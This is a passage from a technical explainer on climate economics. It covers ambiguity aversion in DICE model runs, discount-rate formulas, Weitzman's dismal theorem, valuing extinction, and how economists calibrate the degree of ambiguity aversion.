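The models differ on the climate by the same amount in both columns. But with Weitzman's damages, the gap between their expected utilities is 12 times as wide. The premium grows roughly with the square of that gap, so it is about 100 times as large.

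Abatement reduces the premium because, with lower emissions, less of future consumption depends on the climate sensitivity. In the DICE runs, consumption on the 560 ppm path is higher on average than under business as usual and varies less across models, so the gain rises steadily with ξ. A planner would face a trade-off only if one path had higher average consumption and the other had less variation across models. At very high ambiguity aversion, the gain levels off because only the worst model for each path still counts.

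In each run, the planner is certain which damage curve is right, which is a strong assumption. In the small example, though, the premium is large even when she is unsure of the steep curve. If she gives Weitzman's curve a 10 percent chance and Nordhaus's 90 percent, her premium is 1.2 percent, about 60 times as large as with Nordhaus's curve alone. With equal weights on the curves, it is about 2.7 percent, more than if she knew damages were steep, because her doubt about the curve adds to the spread. Millner and colleagues similarly expect a full treatment of ambiguity to produce even larger premiums than theirs. They left out ambiguity about damages because nobody had credible probabilities for it.

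They also left out ambiguity about the cost of abatement, which favours less abatement. They argue that even very expensive abatement would cost little compared with the permanent global catastrophe that a climate sensitivity above 6 degrees would bring. That argument also depends on steep damages. On Nordhaus's curve, 6 degrees of warming costs 9 percent of output, a serious loss but not large enough to make the cost of abatement irrelevant.

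### The discount rate, term by term

Most of the harm from emissions comes long after the spending on abatement, so Millner and colleagues also explain their results through the discount rate. They use a formula from Traeger and from Gollier and Gierlinger for the rate at which an ambiguity-averse planner discounts a certain benefit in the future. It assumes that consumption grows at an uncertain rate, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The mean of this distribution is also uncertain. The planner's beliefs about it follow another normal distribution, with mean g and standard deviation σ₀. If δ is the discount rate on utility, the rate on consumption is

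$$r = \delta + \eta g - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2\right) - \frac{\xi}{2}\,\left|1-\eta^2\right|\sigma_0^2$$

The first term is pure impatience, here 0.1 or 1.5 percent a year. The second reflects growth, because if future people are richer, an extra unit of consumption does them less good and the planner discounts it more. In the DICE runs, growth falls from about 2 percent a year to 1 percent over the 200 years, so with η = 2 this term falls from 4 percent to 2 percent.

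The third term lowers the rate because growth might be lower than expected, and a benefit would then be worth more. The two variances have the same effect in this term, as they do under expected utility. Only the last term involves ambiguity aversion. It contains σ₀², the disagreement about average growth, but not σ², the ordinary risk around that average.

With Nordhaus's damages, each variance is less than a millionth of the average growth rate in every period. If growth is 1.5 percent, η is 2 and ξ is 10, the last term lowers the discount rate by less than 0.0001 percentage points, while the growth term raises it by 3 percentage points. With Weitzman's damages, the spreads relative to average growth are 10 to 100 times as large in the twenty-second century, so the last two terms affect the discount rate more.

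The formula is only a rough guide because it covers a single period and assumes a benefit that is the same however the economy turns out, whereas abatement is most useful in the outcomes where consumption is lowest. The disagreement matters more over longer horizons. If the planner remains unsure of the average growth rate for t years, the same derivation multiplies σ₀² by t, because an error in the average pushes consumption in the same direction every year. Over a century, with η = 2 and ξ = 10, a σ₀ of 0.05 percentage points lowers the discount rate by about 0.04 points. A σ₀ of 0.5 points lowers it by 3.75 points, which is more than the growth term adds when growth is 1.5 percent.

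The formula also helps explain how the gain from abatement changes with η. With Nordhaus's damages, the growth term dominates, so a higher η means heavier discounting and a smaller gain. With Weitzman's damages, the gain falls at first and then rises once η is above 1, because the growth term is proportional to η while the risk and ambiguity terms grow with its square.

### Why the effect disappears when risk aversion equals 1

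At η = 1, the factor |1 − η²| is zero, so ambiguity aversion has no effect on the discount rate. The gains in the DICE runs at ξ = 0 and ξ = 10 are also equal at η = 1, whatever the damages. This may seem to contradict the first section, where a planner with logarithmic utility (η = 1) cared a great deal about disagreement between experts.

The two planners measure ambiguity aversion on different scales. Here ξ applies to percentage differences in utility. Raising consumption by 10 percent changes c^(1−η) by about 9 percent if η is 2, by about 1 percent if η is 1.1, and not at all if η is 1. As η approaches 1, the percentage differences between the models' expected utilities shrink to zero, and so does any penalty from ξ.

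Berger and colleagues' μ applies to consumption instead. To convert one scale into the other, apply the function φ from this experiment to the utility of a certain amount of consumption. For η above 1, the result is proportional to −c^(−(η−1)(1+ξ)), a function with constant relative aversion 1 + (η − 1)(1 + ξ). The same calculation for η below 1 leads to a common formula:

$$\mu = \eta + \xi\,|1-\eta|$$

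With η = 2, a ξ of 10 corresponds to a μ of 12, and a ξ of 50 to a μ of 52. With η = 1.1, a ξ of 10 gives a μ of only 2.1. At η = 1, which is logarithmic utility, μ is 1 for every ξ. The planner's μ then equals her risk aversion, so she is neutral towards ambiguity. The effect disappears here because of the chosen formula, and its absence is no reason to think that people with logarithmic utility should ignore ambiguity. In the working paper, Millner and colleagues point out that the right value of ξ depends on how the economist normalises utility.

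### The size of the loss, and a limit on the distortion

The distorted probability from the first section shows how the size of the loss matters, even without a climate model. Two equally credible experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 1 and 21 percent, an average of 11 percent. The planner has logarithmic utility and an aversion μ of 10. The rows differ only in the share of consumption that the catastrophe would destroy.

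| Share of consumption lost | Distorted probability | Ratio to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.05% | 1.004 |
| 20% | 12.0% | 1.09 |
| 90% | 17.7% | 1.61 |
| 99% | 19.3% | 1.76 |

As in the first section, the experts' disagreement hardly matters unless the loss is large. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern in DICE when they varied the loss from a collapse of the Atlantic circulation.

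However large the loss, the distorted probability never exceeds 21 percent, because the planner only chooses how to weight the experts and neither of them gives a higher figure. This leads to a general limit. Let p_max be the highest probability that any expert gives, w the weight on that expert, and p̄ the weighted average. The other experts' probabilities cannot be negative, so p̄ is at least w times p_max, and therefore

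$$\frac{\hat p}{\bar p} \;\le\; \frac{p_{\max}}{\bar p} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w}$$

With two equally weighted experts, ambiguity aversion can at most double the average probability, and it can reach that limit only if one expert's probability is zero. In the example, it can multiply the average by at most 21/11, or about 1.91. With 20 equally weighted models, the limit is a factor of 20. The same limits apply to maxmin.

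A similar limit applies to the value of prevention, as long as no expert thinks prevention makes a catastrophe more likely. With logarithmic utility, ambiguity aversion can multiply the benefit of a small additional effort by at most 1 divided by the weight given to the expert who thinks the effort works best.

Ambiguity aversion can have a modest effect compared with the size of the loss itself. For an expected-utility planner with logarithmic utility, a catastrophe that destroys 90 percent of consumption is about 230 times as bad as one that destroys 1 percent. Ambiguity aversion adds 61 percent in the example. A planner who faces a very large loss already has a strong reason to prevent it, and most of that reason would remain if the experts agreed.

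The limit is weak, though, when the most pessimistic expert has little weight. If the planner gives 1 percent weight to an expert who considers catastrophe certain, and the other experts put its probability at zero, the average is 1 percent but the distorted probability can approach 100 percent.

The limit also fails for the planner in the previous section who fears that every model is wrong. She doubts the probability inside each model, so she can value the future as if catastrophe were more likely than even the most pessimistic model implies. With a single reference model that gives a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the weight w is 1, so ambiguity aversion over a list of models would change nothing. But if the catastrophe would cost one unit of utility and her penalty θ is 0.25, she values the future as if the probability of catastrophe were 33 percent.

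### Steep damages without a fat tail

Millner and colleagues cut off their probability distributions at 10 degrees, so their runs do not support attributing the large effect with Weitzman's damage function to fat tails. A distribution has a fat tail when its probabilities shrink slowly as outcomes become more extreme, but in these runs every value above 10 degrees had probability zero. The effect is easy to mistake for a result about fat tails because Weitzman is best known for his dismal theorem, which concerns fat-tailed distributions.

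The runs with the two damage functions used the same 20 distributions. Only the damages differed, so the shape of the distributions cannot explain why the effect is tiny with one function and large with the other. The example with 2.5 and 6 degrees has only two possible outcomes and no tail, and steep damages still raised the ambiguity premium about a hundredfold.

The upper part of the distributions still matters, because severe warming is likely only if the climate sensitivity is high. If every distribution had put almost no probability above, say, 4 degrees, Weitzman's curve would have made much less difference. A large effect requires distributions that assign different probabilities to high sensitivity and a damage function that makes severe warming very harmful, but it does not require distributions that extend without limit.

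### Damage estimates since then

If so much depends on the damage function, better estimates of damages could settle how much ambiguity aversion matters for climate policy. The most prominent recent attempt was *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in *Nature* in April 2024. They used historical data to estimate how changes in temperature and rainfall affect economic growth, then projected the effects into the future. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), they used data for regions within countries, while earlier work had used national data, and focused on losses by mid-century. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, based the damages in its climate scenarios on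 the study, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

The published study did not withstand criticism. In July 2024, *Nature* corrected a minor error in it, which had presented some figures as decimals instead of percentage points. In August 2025, Kotz and his co-authors released a new analysis in response to other scientists' criticism, according to the institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025). The new results showed a smaller economic impact, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025).

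On 3 December 2025 the authors retracted the paper. They told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the issues raised and had corrected the economic data and their method. According to the institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), *Nature* judged the changes too extensive for a correction, and the authors planned to submit a new version for peer review.

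EDHEC Climate Institute argues that the dispute over the true figure does not remove the threat. A lower estimate of mid-century damages still gives an expected-utility planner reason to abate somewhat less than the original study implied. The dispute matters less for the ambiguity premium, because the premium in Millner and colleagues' runs comes mostly from what happens at around 5 degrees of warming or more, and neither the original study nor its revision could draw on data from an economy that warm. Weitzman's figure of 25 percent damages at 5 degrees lies within the range of the three damage curves that Berger and Marinacci compared, and data from a cooler world may never show which curve is closest to the truth.

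## Do fat tails justify strong action without ambiguity aversion?

Fat tails can justify strong action without ambiguity aversion if utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem made this argument famous. Its planner maximises expected utility, so she averages the models into one distribution and has no aversion to ambiguity. If extinction is instead a very large but finite loss, the tail matters less, and ambiguity aversion can have a separate effect.

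### The dismal theorem step by step

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used a model with two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after climate damages. The planner's utility is c^(1−η)/(1−η), and β is her discount factor. The theorem is about the price P, the amount of consumption she would give up today for one certain extra unit in the future:

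$$P = \beta\,E\big[C^{-\eta}\big]$$

1. A known spread. Suppose that ln C follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. If the planner knows both, P equals β exp(−ηm + η²s²/2), which is finite.
2. An unknown scale parameter. In fact she doesn't know s, which Weitzman compares to the climate sensitivity because it amplifies shocks. Her initial belief about s falls as a power of s, a standard way to express ignorance about a scale.
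3. Few observations. She learns from a limited number of data points, which might be scientific studies. They make large values of s less likely, but her belief still falls only as a power of s, though a steeper one.
4. A fat-tailed prediction. Averaging the normal distributions over all values of s gives a Student's t distribution for ln C. It looks much like a normal distribution in the middle, but has fat tails.
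5. Utility without a floor. To find P, she averages the formula in step 1 over s. The factor exp(η²s²/2) grows faster than any power of s shrinks, so P is infinite.

The normal distribution is the simplest case, but the result also holds for many other distributions and for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero.

Each value of s is a model in the decision theorists' sense, so the planner faces ambiguity. Weitzman suggests that ambiguity aversion may be unnecessary here, because a planner who maximizes expected utility already fears an unknown s much more than a known one. But she would fear it just as much if everyone agreed on the fat-tailed distribution.

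### How low can consumption fall?

Weitzman kept the price finite by putting a floor under consumption. The floor depends on a parameter λ, the rate at which society trades consumption against the probability of its own end. This resembles the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to reduce their risk of death. That value is roughly 100 times yearly consumption per person, and he presumed that the figure for civilisation is much higher. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), so a λ of 100 means that consumption cannot fall below about 1 percent of today's level. The exact theorem is that P grows without limit as λ does.

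The table gives P for η = 2 and β = 1 when ln C is centred on 1 with a scale of 0.5. The t distribution's degrees of freedom rise with the amount of data.

| λ | Floor on consumption | P if s is known | P with 10 degrees of freedom | P with 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.22 | 0.28 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.31 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.22 | 0.47 | About 2,100 |
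| Infinite | None | 0.22 | Infinite | Infinite |

At the values of λ that Weitzman discusses, the fat tail barely affects the answer with 10 degrees of freedom but determines it with 4. Once the floor is fixed, enough data make the tail negligible, but lowering the floor far enough makes it decisive again.

Weitzman therefore thinks the theorem matters more for the climate than for asteroids, where we know a lot about the odds from orbits and past collisions. He lists runaway computer systems among other catastrophes that might need this kind of analysis, although his intuition was that none was as critical as climate change.

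### An infinite price and a finite policy

The theorem doesn't imply any particular policy, as William Nordhaus and others have pointed out. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, showed that if the first unit of future consumption is infinitely valuable, it follows only that the planner should transfer some consumption to the future. Suppose that future consumption will be 0 with probability 1 percent and otherwise the same as today's, that η is 2, and that the planner doesn't discount. The first unit is infinitely valuable to her, but the best transfer is only about 13 percent of today's consumption. If the probability is 0.01 percent, the best transfer is about 3 percent.

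This reply assumes that a transfer is certain to arrive. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, doubts that climate policy can offer any such guarantee. (Antony Millner also led the DICE study in the previous section.) In his version, abatement only makes extreme warming less likely. If the probability density of warming T falls as T^(−g) and consumption falls as T^(−γ), expected utility is finite only if

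$$g > 1 + \gamma(\eta-1)$$

A well-known theoretical distribution of climate sensitivity has g = 2. With the damages in DICE, γ is also 2, so expected utility is finite only if η is below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damages, η must be below about 1.15. Abatement may raise g, but if no policy raises it enough, expected utility is minus infinity under every policy. In Millner and colleagues' main runs, with η = 2, expected utility stayed finite because of the cut-off at 10 degrees.

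### Is the tail fat enough?

In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions on both uncertainty and preferences. He found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply. An earlier draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010), looked for evidence of fat tails in economic history by collecting declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Many of these declines were due to wars or swings in commodity prices.

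Suppose that the probability of consumption falling below a share x of its former level is proportional to x^κ. The price P is then finite only if η is below κ. Nordhaus estimated κ at about 4.2 for all the large declines and between 2.3 and 2.4 for two samples of the most severe ones. He took 3 as a representative value and concluded that P would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than most estimates of η. But he appears to have mixed up two exponents. His κ describes the cumulative probability, so P becomes infinite once η reaches 3 if κ is 3. For the most severe declines, the threshold is about 2.3, which is close to the usual η of 2 given the size of the statistical errors. Expected utility, unlike P, stays finite until η reaches κ + 1. Also, a war in one country, with the rest of the world intact, is limited evidence about a global collapse.

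Nordhaus also used ice-core data to argue that the climate sensitivity cannot be above about 12 degrees. Millner adds that warming by any given date would be limited even if the sensitivity were unlimited, because a more sensitive climate takes longer to reach equilibrium. Neither argument puts a limit on the damage. Millner thinks it absurd to assume, as most integrated assessment models do, that some consumption remains however hot the planet gets. If η is 1 or more, any positive probability of zero consumption makes expected utility minus infinity, even without a fat tail.

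A different initial belief about s might also avoid the problem, but the probability it gives to large values of s would have to fall at least as fast as the tail of a normal distribution. Millner notes that another standard method for expressing ignorance leads to an exponential distribution for s, and says that the prediction is then thin-tailed. The prediction's tail does become thinner than any power law, but if ln C is normal for a given s, the factor exp(η²s²/2) outgrows the exponential decline and P is still infinite.

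Anthoff and Tol (2022), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, estimated how fat the tail is in the distributions of the social cost of carbon from three integrated assessment models. If the tail is fat enough, the average does not converge, however many simulations the economist runs. Results from two of the models do not support the theorem. Results from the third do at low discount rates with most statistical methods, and a collection of previously published estimates gives qualified support. The test is useful for learning what a model implies, but a model whose damages stay moderate at high temperatures will probably have a tail thin enough for the average to converge, whether or not that is true of the real economy.

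### Valuing extinction as a finite loss

Utility without a floor also has consequences that few people would accept. In an example from Nordhaus, the world can deflect an asteroid for 10 trillion dollars. If η is above 1 and zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay even if the probability of impact is one in 10 to the power of a million. Societies do not behave like this, and neither do individuals, who accept small risks of death for modest rewards.

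A finite λ limits what society should pay. With Weitzman's utility function and η = 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of extinction is

$$w = \frac{q\lambda}{1+q\lambda}$$

If λ is 1,000, eliminating a one-in-a-billion risk is worth a millionth of consumption, while eliminating a 0.5 percent risk is worth 83 percent of consumption, a figure Weitzman gives. So a finite value of life can justify drastic action when the probability isn't tiny. The economist Charles Jones has applied the same reasoning to AI.

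In *Expected Utility and Catastrophic Risk in a Stochastic Economy–Climate Model* (2020), Masako Ikefuji and colleagues added random shocks to DICE and confirmed that the standard utility function breaks down when the shocks have heavy tails. They then derived the conditions a utility function must meet for both expected utility and P to remain finite under such shocks.

Millner proposes a function of this kind, proportional to −(ν + c/η)^(1−η) for η above 1. This is the standard utility function when ν is zero, but when ν is positive, both utility and marginal utility are finite at zero consumption. In his example, with η = 4 and a very fat-tailed distribution, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 lowers P by a factor of about 100 million. P hardly depends on ν when ν is above 1, so he suggests choosing a value in that range.

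However, they imply a very low value of life. λ is the utility lost when consumption falls from 1 to 0, divided by the marginal utility at 1. With η = 4 and ν = 1, λ is only 1.6, so removing a 1% risk of losing everything would be worth about 1.6% of consumption. A λ of 100 requires a ν of about 0.05, and P is still sensitive to ν at that level. Bounding utility removes the infinity, but with a realistic value of life the answer still depends heavily on how bad extinction is.

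Millner also shows that society's utility may be unbounded even if every individual's is bounded. In his example, people differ in risk aversion, and the planner adds up their utilities. A tiny number of extremely risk-averse people can then make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society. This result depends on how the planner scales each person's utility. If she rescales everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1, the average also lies between 0 and 1.

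### Aversion to risk over whole histories

Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks*, found a case for strong action that depends on neither fat tails nor ambiguity aversion. Their planner knows the probability of a collapse at each level of pollution. After the collapse, welfare is fixed at a level that her earlier choices don't affect.

The standard planner adds up utility over time and discounts it at a rate θ. She is indifferent to risk over this total. Bommier and colleagues compare her with a planner who doesn't discount future utility for its own sake, but is averse to risk over the whole history. If utility before the collapse adds up to S, the second planner values that history at

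$$\frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon S}}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε measures her aversion. She would rather have a history of middling length for certain than a gamble between a very short one and a very long one.

The two planners can behave identically when the risk of collapse is outside their control. Suppose consumption is constant, u is its utility above the post-collapse level, u′ is its marginal utility, and h is the yearly probability of collapse. The standard planner discounts future consumption at the rate r = θ + h, and the other at r = h + εu. An economist who observes only the interest rate cannot tell them apart. But working out what each would pay for a small reduction in the immediate risk of collapse gives very different results:

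$$\lambda_{\text{standard}} = \frac{u}{u'\,r}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{history}} = \frac{u}{u'\,h}$$

The second value is r/h times the first, or 100 times if the discount rate r is 1 percent a year and the risk of collapse h is 0.01 percent a year. When collapse is unlikely, the planner expects a long history. Another unit of consumption adds little to that history, but an early collapse would lose almost all of it. In a climate simulation based on DICE, Bommier and colleagues found that switching to this criterion affected policy about as much as multiplying the probability of collapse by 100. They do not argue that either criterion is better.

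### What is left for ambiguity aversion?

If expected utility is minus infinity under every policy, ambiguity aversion makes no difference. A concave function φ can only lower the planner's valuation, which is already minus infinity. Neither an ambiguity-averse planner nor an expected-utility planner can rank the policies without a further rule.

But ambiguity aversion can cause this breakdown even when expected utility is finite. Suppose that η is 2 and that the probability density the planner assigns to the variance s² falls exponentially at a rate b. Expected utility for a given s is then proportional to −exp(s²/2), and its average over s is finite if b is above 0.5. With the ambiguity aversion ξ from the previous section, the exponent becomes (1 + ξ)s²/2, so b has to be above (1 + ξ)/2, which is 5.5 when ξ is 10. For any b between 0.5 and 5.5, only the planner who is ambiguity-averse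 at that ξ thinks the future is infinitely bad.

When utility is bounded, both effects are finite and can be compared. Suppose that two equally credible experts put the probability of extinction at 0.1 and 0.9 percent, an average of 0.5 percent. If η is 2 and the planner's aversion to model uncertainty is μ, the share w that she would pay to remove the risk satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1-w} = \left[\tfrac12(1+0.001\lambda)^{\mu-1} + \tfrac12(1+0.009\lambda)^{\mu-1}\right]^{1/(\mu-1)}$$

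She is neutral towards ambiguity at μ = 2.

| λ | Share she would pay if neutral | Share she would pay at μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 33% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 98.0% | 98.8% |

Ambiguity aversion matters most in the middle of the table. It adds little when the loss is small, as in the earlier examples, or when λ is so high that even a neutral planner would pay nearly everything. In this example, the value placed on extinction matters more than ambiguity aversion, but a more lopsided disagreement among experts can reverse that. If 19 of 20 equally credible experts put the probability at zero and the last puts it at 10 percent, the average is still 0.5 percent. With λ = 100, a neutral planner would again pay 33 percent, but an ambiguity-averse planner with μ = 10 would pay 87 percent.

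These approaches require different assumptions about extinction. The dismal theorem gives an infinite price only if extinction is infinitely bad, which leaves the planner no obvious way to choose between preventing one catastrophe and another. A planner with bounded utility has to choose a finite λ, and the usual estimates may be a poor guide because they measure what people pay to protect themselves in a world that would continue without them. Bommier and colleagues' approach also requires judging that an early end to history is worse than its effect on history's average length would suggest.

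None of these criteria settles how much the loss of future generations should count. Millner points out that Weitzman's formula implicitly uses the average utility of whoever is alive, so population size makes no difference. He prefers a criterion that subtracts a fixed critical level from each person's utility and adds up the results. Misery among a few survivors then counts for less than in Weitzman's formula, because fewer people suffer it. Extinction would still count as an enormous loss if many future people would otherwise have had lives above the critical level.

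## How is the degree of ambiguity aversion chosen?

Decision theory does not specify how averse to ambiguity a planner should be. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own model, where the theory only reduces a large sensitivity analysis to one or two parameters. Economists have set those parameters using laboratory gambles, asset prices and a statistical test of how easily data could distinguish two models.

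### A gamble on economic growth

The value of 10 that Millner, Dietz and Heal treat as typical comes from a thought experiment by Gierlinger and Gollier (2010), in *Socially efficient discounting under ambiguity aversion*. In the experiment, the economy will either grow by 20 percent over the next ten years, with probability π, or not grow at all. Nobody knows π, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The task is to find the guaranteed growth rate that would be just as good as this gamble.

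With a risk aversion of 2, the utility of consumption c is −1/c. If consumption is 1 today, it will be 1.2 or 1 in ten years, so expected utility for a given π is −(1 − π/6). The function for ambiguity aversion is the same as in the DICE experiment, with the parameter ξ. The equivalent certain growth rate G therefore satisfies

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+G}\right)^{1+\xi} = \int_0^1\left(1-\frac{\pi}{6}\right)^{1+\xi}d\pi = \frac{6}{2+\xi}\left[1-\left(\frac56\right)^{2+\xi}\right]$$

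| Ambiguity aversion (ξ) | Equivalent certain growth | Ambiguity premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 0 |
| 5 | 8.4% | 0.7 points |
| 7 | 8.1% | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 7.7% | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 4.3% | 4.8 points |

In a survey of the experimental evidence, the economist Colin Camerer reported that people give up about 10 percent of a gamble's expected value to avoid this kind of ambiguity. Expected growth here is 10 percent, so the premium should be about one percentage point. Gierlinger and Gollier conclude that ξ is between 5 and 10, and the equation gives a value close to 7.

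Millner and colleagues used the top of this range as their representative case and called the method "by no means the last word". With ambiguity aversion set to 50, the highest value in their runs, a person would give up almost half of expected growth to avoid the ambiguity, which is about five times what Camerer's survey suggests.

Even within the range from 5 to 10, the choice of ξ can matter a great deal. Gierlinger and Gollier apply this range to a planner who expects growth of 2 percent a year but thinks the true average could be anywhere from 0 to 4 percent. Her discount rate for a sure benefit in 30 years is 4.98 percent at ξ = 0, 2.73 percent at ξ = 5 and 0.48 percent at ξ = 10. At these rates, a benefit of 100 dollars is worth about 22, 44 and 87 dollars today. In the DICE runs with Nordhaus's damages, a ξ of 10 hardly changed the discount rate, because the models projected nearly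 the same growth.

### Asset prices

Economists can choose the degree of ambiguity aversion that makes a model's returns on shares and safe assets match the historical ones. Shares have historically earned much more than safe assets, and standard models can explain this only if investors are implausibly averse to risk. Ambiguity aversion offers another explanation. Investors cannot directly observe whether the economy is in a good or a bad phase, so they have to infer it from the data. If they are averse to ambiguity, they give extra weight to the bad phase and demand a higher return for holding shares.

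Ju and Miao (2009), in *Ambiguity, Learning, and Asset Returns*, built a model of this kind in which consumption and dividends switch between hidden regimes. The model matches the average extra return on shares, how much that extra return varies, and the average return on safe assets. Their value for ambiguity aversion is 8.864, which Millner and colleagues consider roughly consistent with the range obtained from gambles.

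The method is not precise enough to justify three decimal places. Gallant, Jahan-Parvar and Liu (2018), in *Does Smooth Ambiguity Matter for Asset Pricing?*, noted that existing studies of ambiguity and asset prices had only used calibration. Calibration finds a value that reproduces a few chosen averages, but it does not measure how strongly the data count against other values. The result also depends on the rest of the model. If investors demand high returns partly because they fear a rare economic disaster, a model without disasters will attribute too much of those returns to ambiguity aversion.

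### Detection error probabilities

For a planner who fears that her model is wrong, the parameter is the penalty θ on her imagined opponent. Economists often set it by asking whether a statistician with the available data could tell the reference model from the distorted one. She picks whichever model makes the data more likely. The detection error probability is the average of her two error rates:

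$$e = \tfrac12\Pr(\text{picks distorted}\mid\text{reference true}) + \tfrac12\Pr(\text{picks reference}\mid\text{distorted true})$$

If the models are identical, she can only guess, and e is 50 percent. If the data always reveal the true model, e is zero. Economists commonly accept a distortion if e is at least 10 percent. Some require 20 percent, which allows the planner less ambiguity aversion.

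Suppose the reference model gives a 5 percent chance of a flood each year and the distorted model gives 12.5 percent. After one year of records, e is 46 percent. It falls to 17 percent after 50 years and 9 percent after 100. With a threshold of 10 percent, a planner with 50 years of records may reasonably worry that floods are as common as the distorted model implies, but one with 100 years of records should not.

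The test is also strict about temperature trends. In the numerical runs of Jensen and Traeger, random weather shifts the yearly global temperature with a standard deviation of 0.11 degrees. If these shifts are independent from year to year and the starting temperature is known, then with 50 years of data the opponent can add only about 0.14 degrees per century to a linear trend before e falls below 10 percent. With 20 years of data, the limit is about 0.5 degrees per century.

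The test rules out very little for a catastrophe that can happen only once. In the earlier example, the reference model gave a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that would lower utility by one unit. The table shows e for a statistician who sees whether the catastrophe happens.

| Penalty θ | Tilted probability of catastrophe | Detection error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 39% |
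| 0.25 | 74% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 3% |

A threshold of 10 percent would let the opponent raise the probability from 5 to 85 percent, and a threshold of 20 percent would allow an increase to 65 percent. These limits apply only if the statistician can wait for the outcome. The planner has to act before then, and if the earlier data contain no information about the catastrophe, e is 50 percent however strong the distortion. The same is true of damages at 5 degrees of warming, so the test is least useful for the part of the climate problem where ambiguity aversion matters most.

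For their 2021 model, Barnett and colleagues instead judged directly whether the tilted probabilities looked reasonable.

A maxmin planner has no parameter for the degree of ambiguity aversion, but the economist still has to decide which models the planner considers. Jensen and Traeger did not take their model to the maxmin limit because their normal distribution for climate sensitivity allows worlds that are far too bad. They would have had to exclude some of those worlds, and the planner's policy would then have depended on which ones they excluded.

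### Experiments with climate policymakers

The gambles in Camerer's survey provide little evidence about climate policymakers, so Berger and Bosetti (2020) ran an experiment at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris for *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* According to an outline of the paper, *Berger and Bosetti (2020) on Ambiguity Attitudes of Policymakers* (2022), they collected data from 80 policymakers and ran a laboratory version with 189 university students.

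The policymakers were generally averse to ambiguity. Berger and Bosetti included compound risks to study whether this aversion was a mistake. In a compound risk, one lottery with known odds determines the odds of another. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a player draws from an urn with 20 winning balls out of 100 or one with 80. The overall chance of winning is 50 percent, but someone who has trouble combining the two steps may dislike the bet anyway. If people avoid unknown probabilities only because they find them similarly confusing, ambiguity aversion looks more like an error than a preference.

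Berger and Bosetti conclude that the policymakers' ambiguity aversion came from an intrinsic preference about unknown probabilities, and not necessarily from irrational behaviour. Attitudes to compound risk varied with the policymakers' country of origin and quantitative sophistication, while attitudes to ambiguity did not. If ambiguity aversion came mainly from difficulty with arithmetic, the more quantitatively sophisticated policymakers should have shown less of it.

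Any percentage estimated from a sample of only 80 people has a margin of error of up to 11 points, even if the participants are a random sample of delegates. The finding that policymakers are generally ambiguity-averse also does not provide a value for ξ. Estimating ξ requires measuring risk aversion as well, because ambiguity aversion is the extra dislike of uncertainty beyond it. Another experiment, *Characterizing ambiguity attitudes using model uncertainty* (2020), measured attitudes to risk and to model uncertainty together to quantify their strength. Whether a government should adopt its negotiators' attitudes is a separate question.

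### The parameter depends on how utility is written

Adding a constant to the planner's utility function doesn't change her choices under expected utility, but it can in the smooth ambiguity model with a fixed ξ, because ξ applies to percentage differences in expected utility.

In the growth gamble, expected utility lies between −1 and −0.83. Subtracting 1 from utility moves this range to between −2 and −1.83. The range is equally wide but about half as large in percentage terms. At ξ = 7, the ambiguity premium falls from 1 percentage point to 0.5, and raising it back to 1 requires a ξ of about 14.

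Another common way to write the same utility function is 1 − 1/c, which represents the same attitude to risk but equals zero when c is 1. Expected utility in the gamble then lies between zero and one sixth. With the version of φ for positive utility, U^(1−ξ)/(1−ξ), anyone with a ξ of 2 or more would value the gamble as if growth were certain to be zero.

A similar problem arises when economists take a value of ξ from a one-period gamble and apply it to welfare over many years. Winning the growth gamble changes utility by a sixth. Welfare in Jensen and Traeger's model covers the whole future, so a loss of the same size that lasted only a few years would change welfare by a much smaller percentage, and the same ξ would have much less effect.

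### From small gambles to large losses

Camerer's figure of 10 percent comes from experiments with modest prizes, but Gierlinger and Gollier apply it to a gamble over a fifth of everyone's consumption. The result depends heavily on the size of the gamble, and they could have chosen a larger or smaller one. The table gives the value of ξ that would produce a 10 percent premium for gambles of different sizes, using the same method.

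| Possible gain in consumption | Ambiguity aversion (ξ) for a 10% premium |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1,200 |
| 2% | About 60 |
| 20% | About 7 |
| 100% | About 2 |

For small gambles, the ξ needed to produce a 10 percent premium is roughly 1.2 divided by the possible gain, so no single value can produce that premium for both a laboratory prize and a global loss. If a person with 100,000 dollars and a ξ of 7 counted her winnings as part of her wealth, she would pay only about 3 cents to remove the ambiguity from a bet on a 100-dollar prize. Experiments suggest that people pay about 5 dollars.

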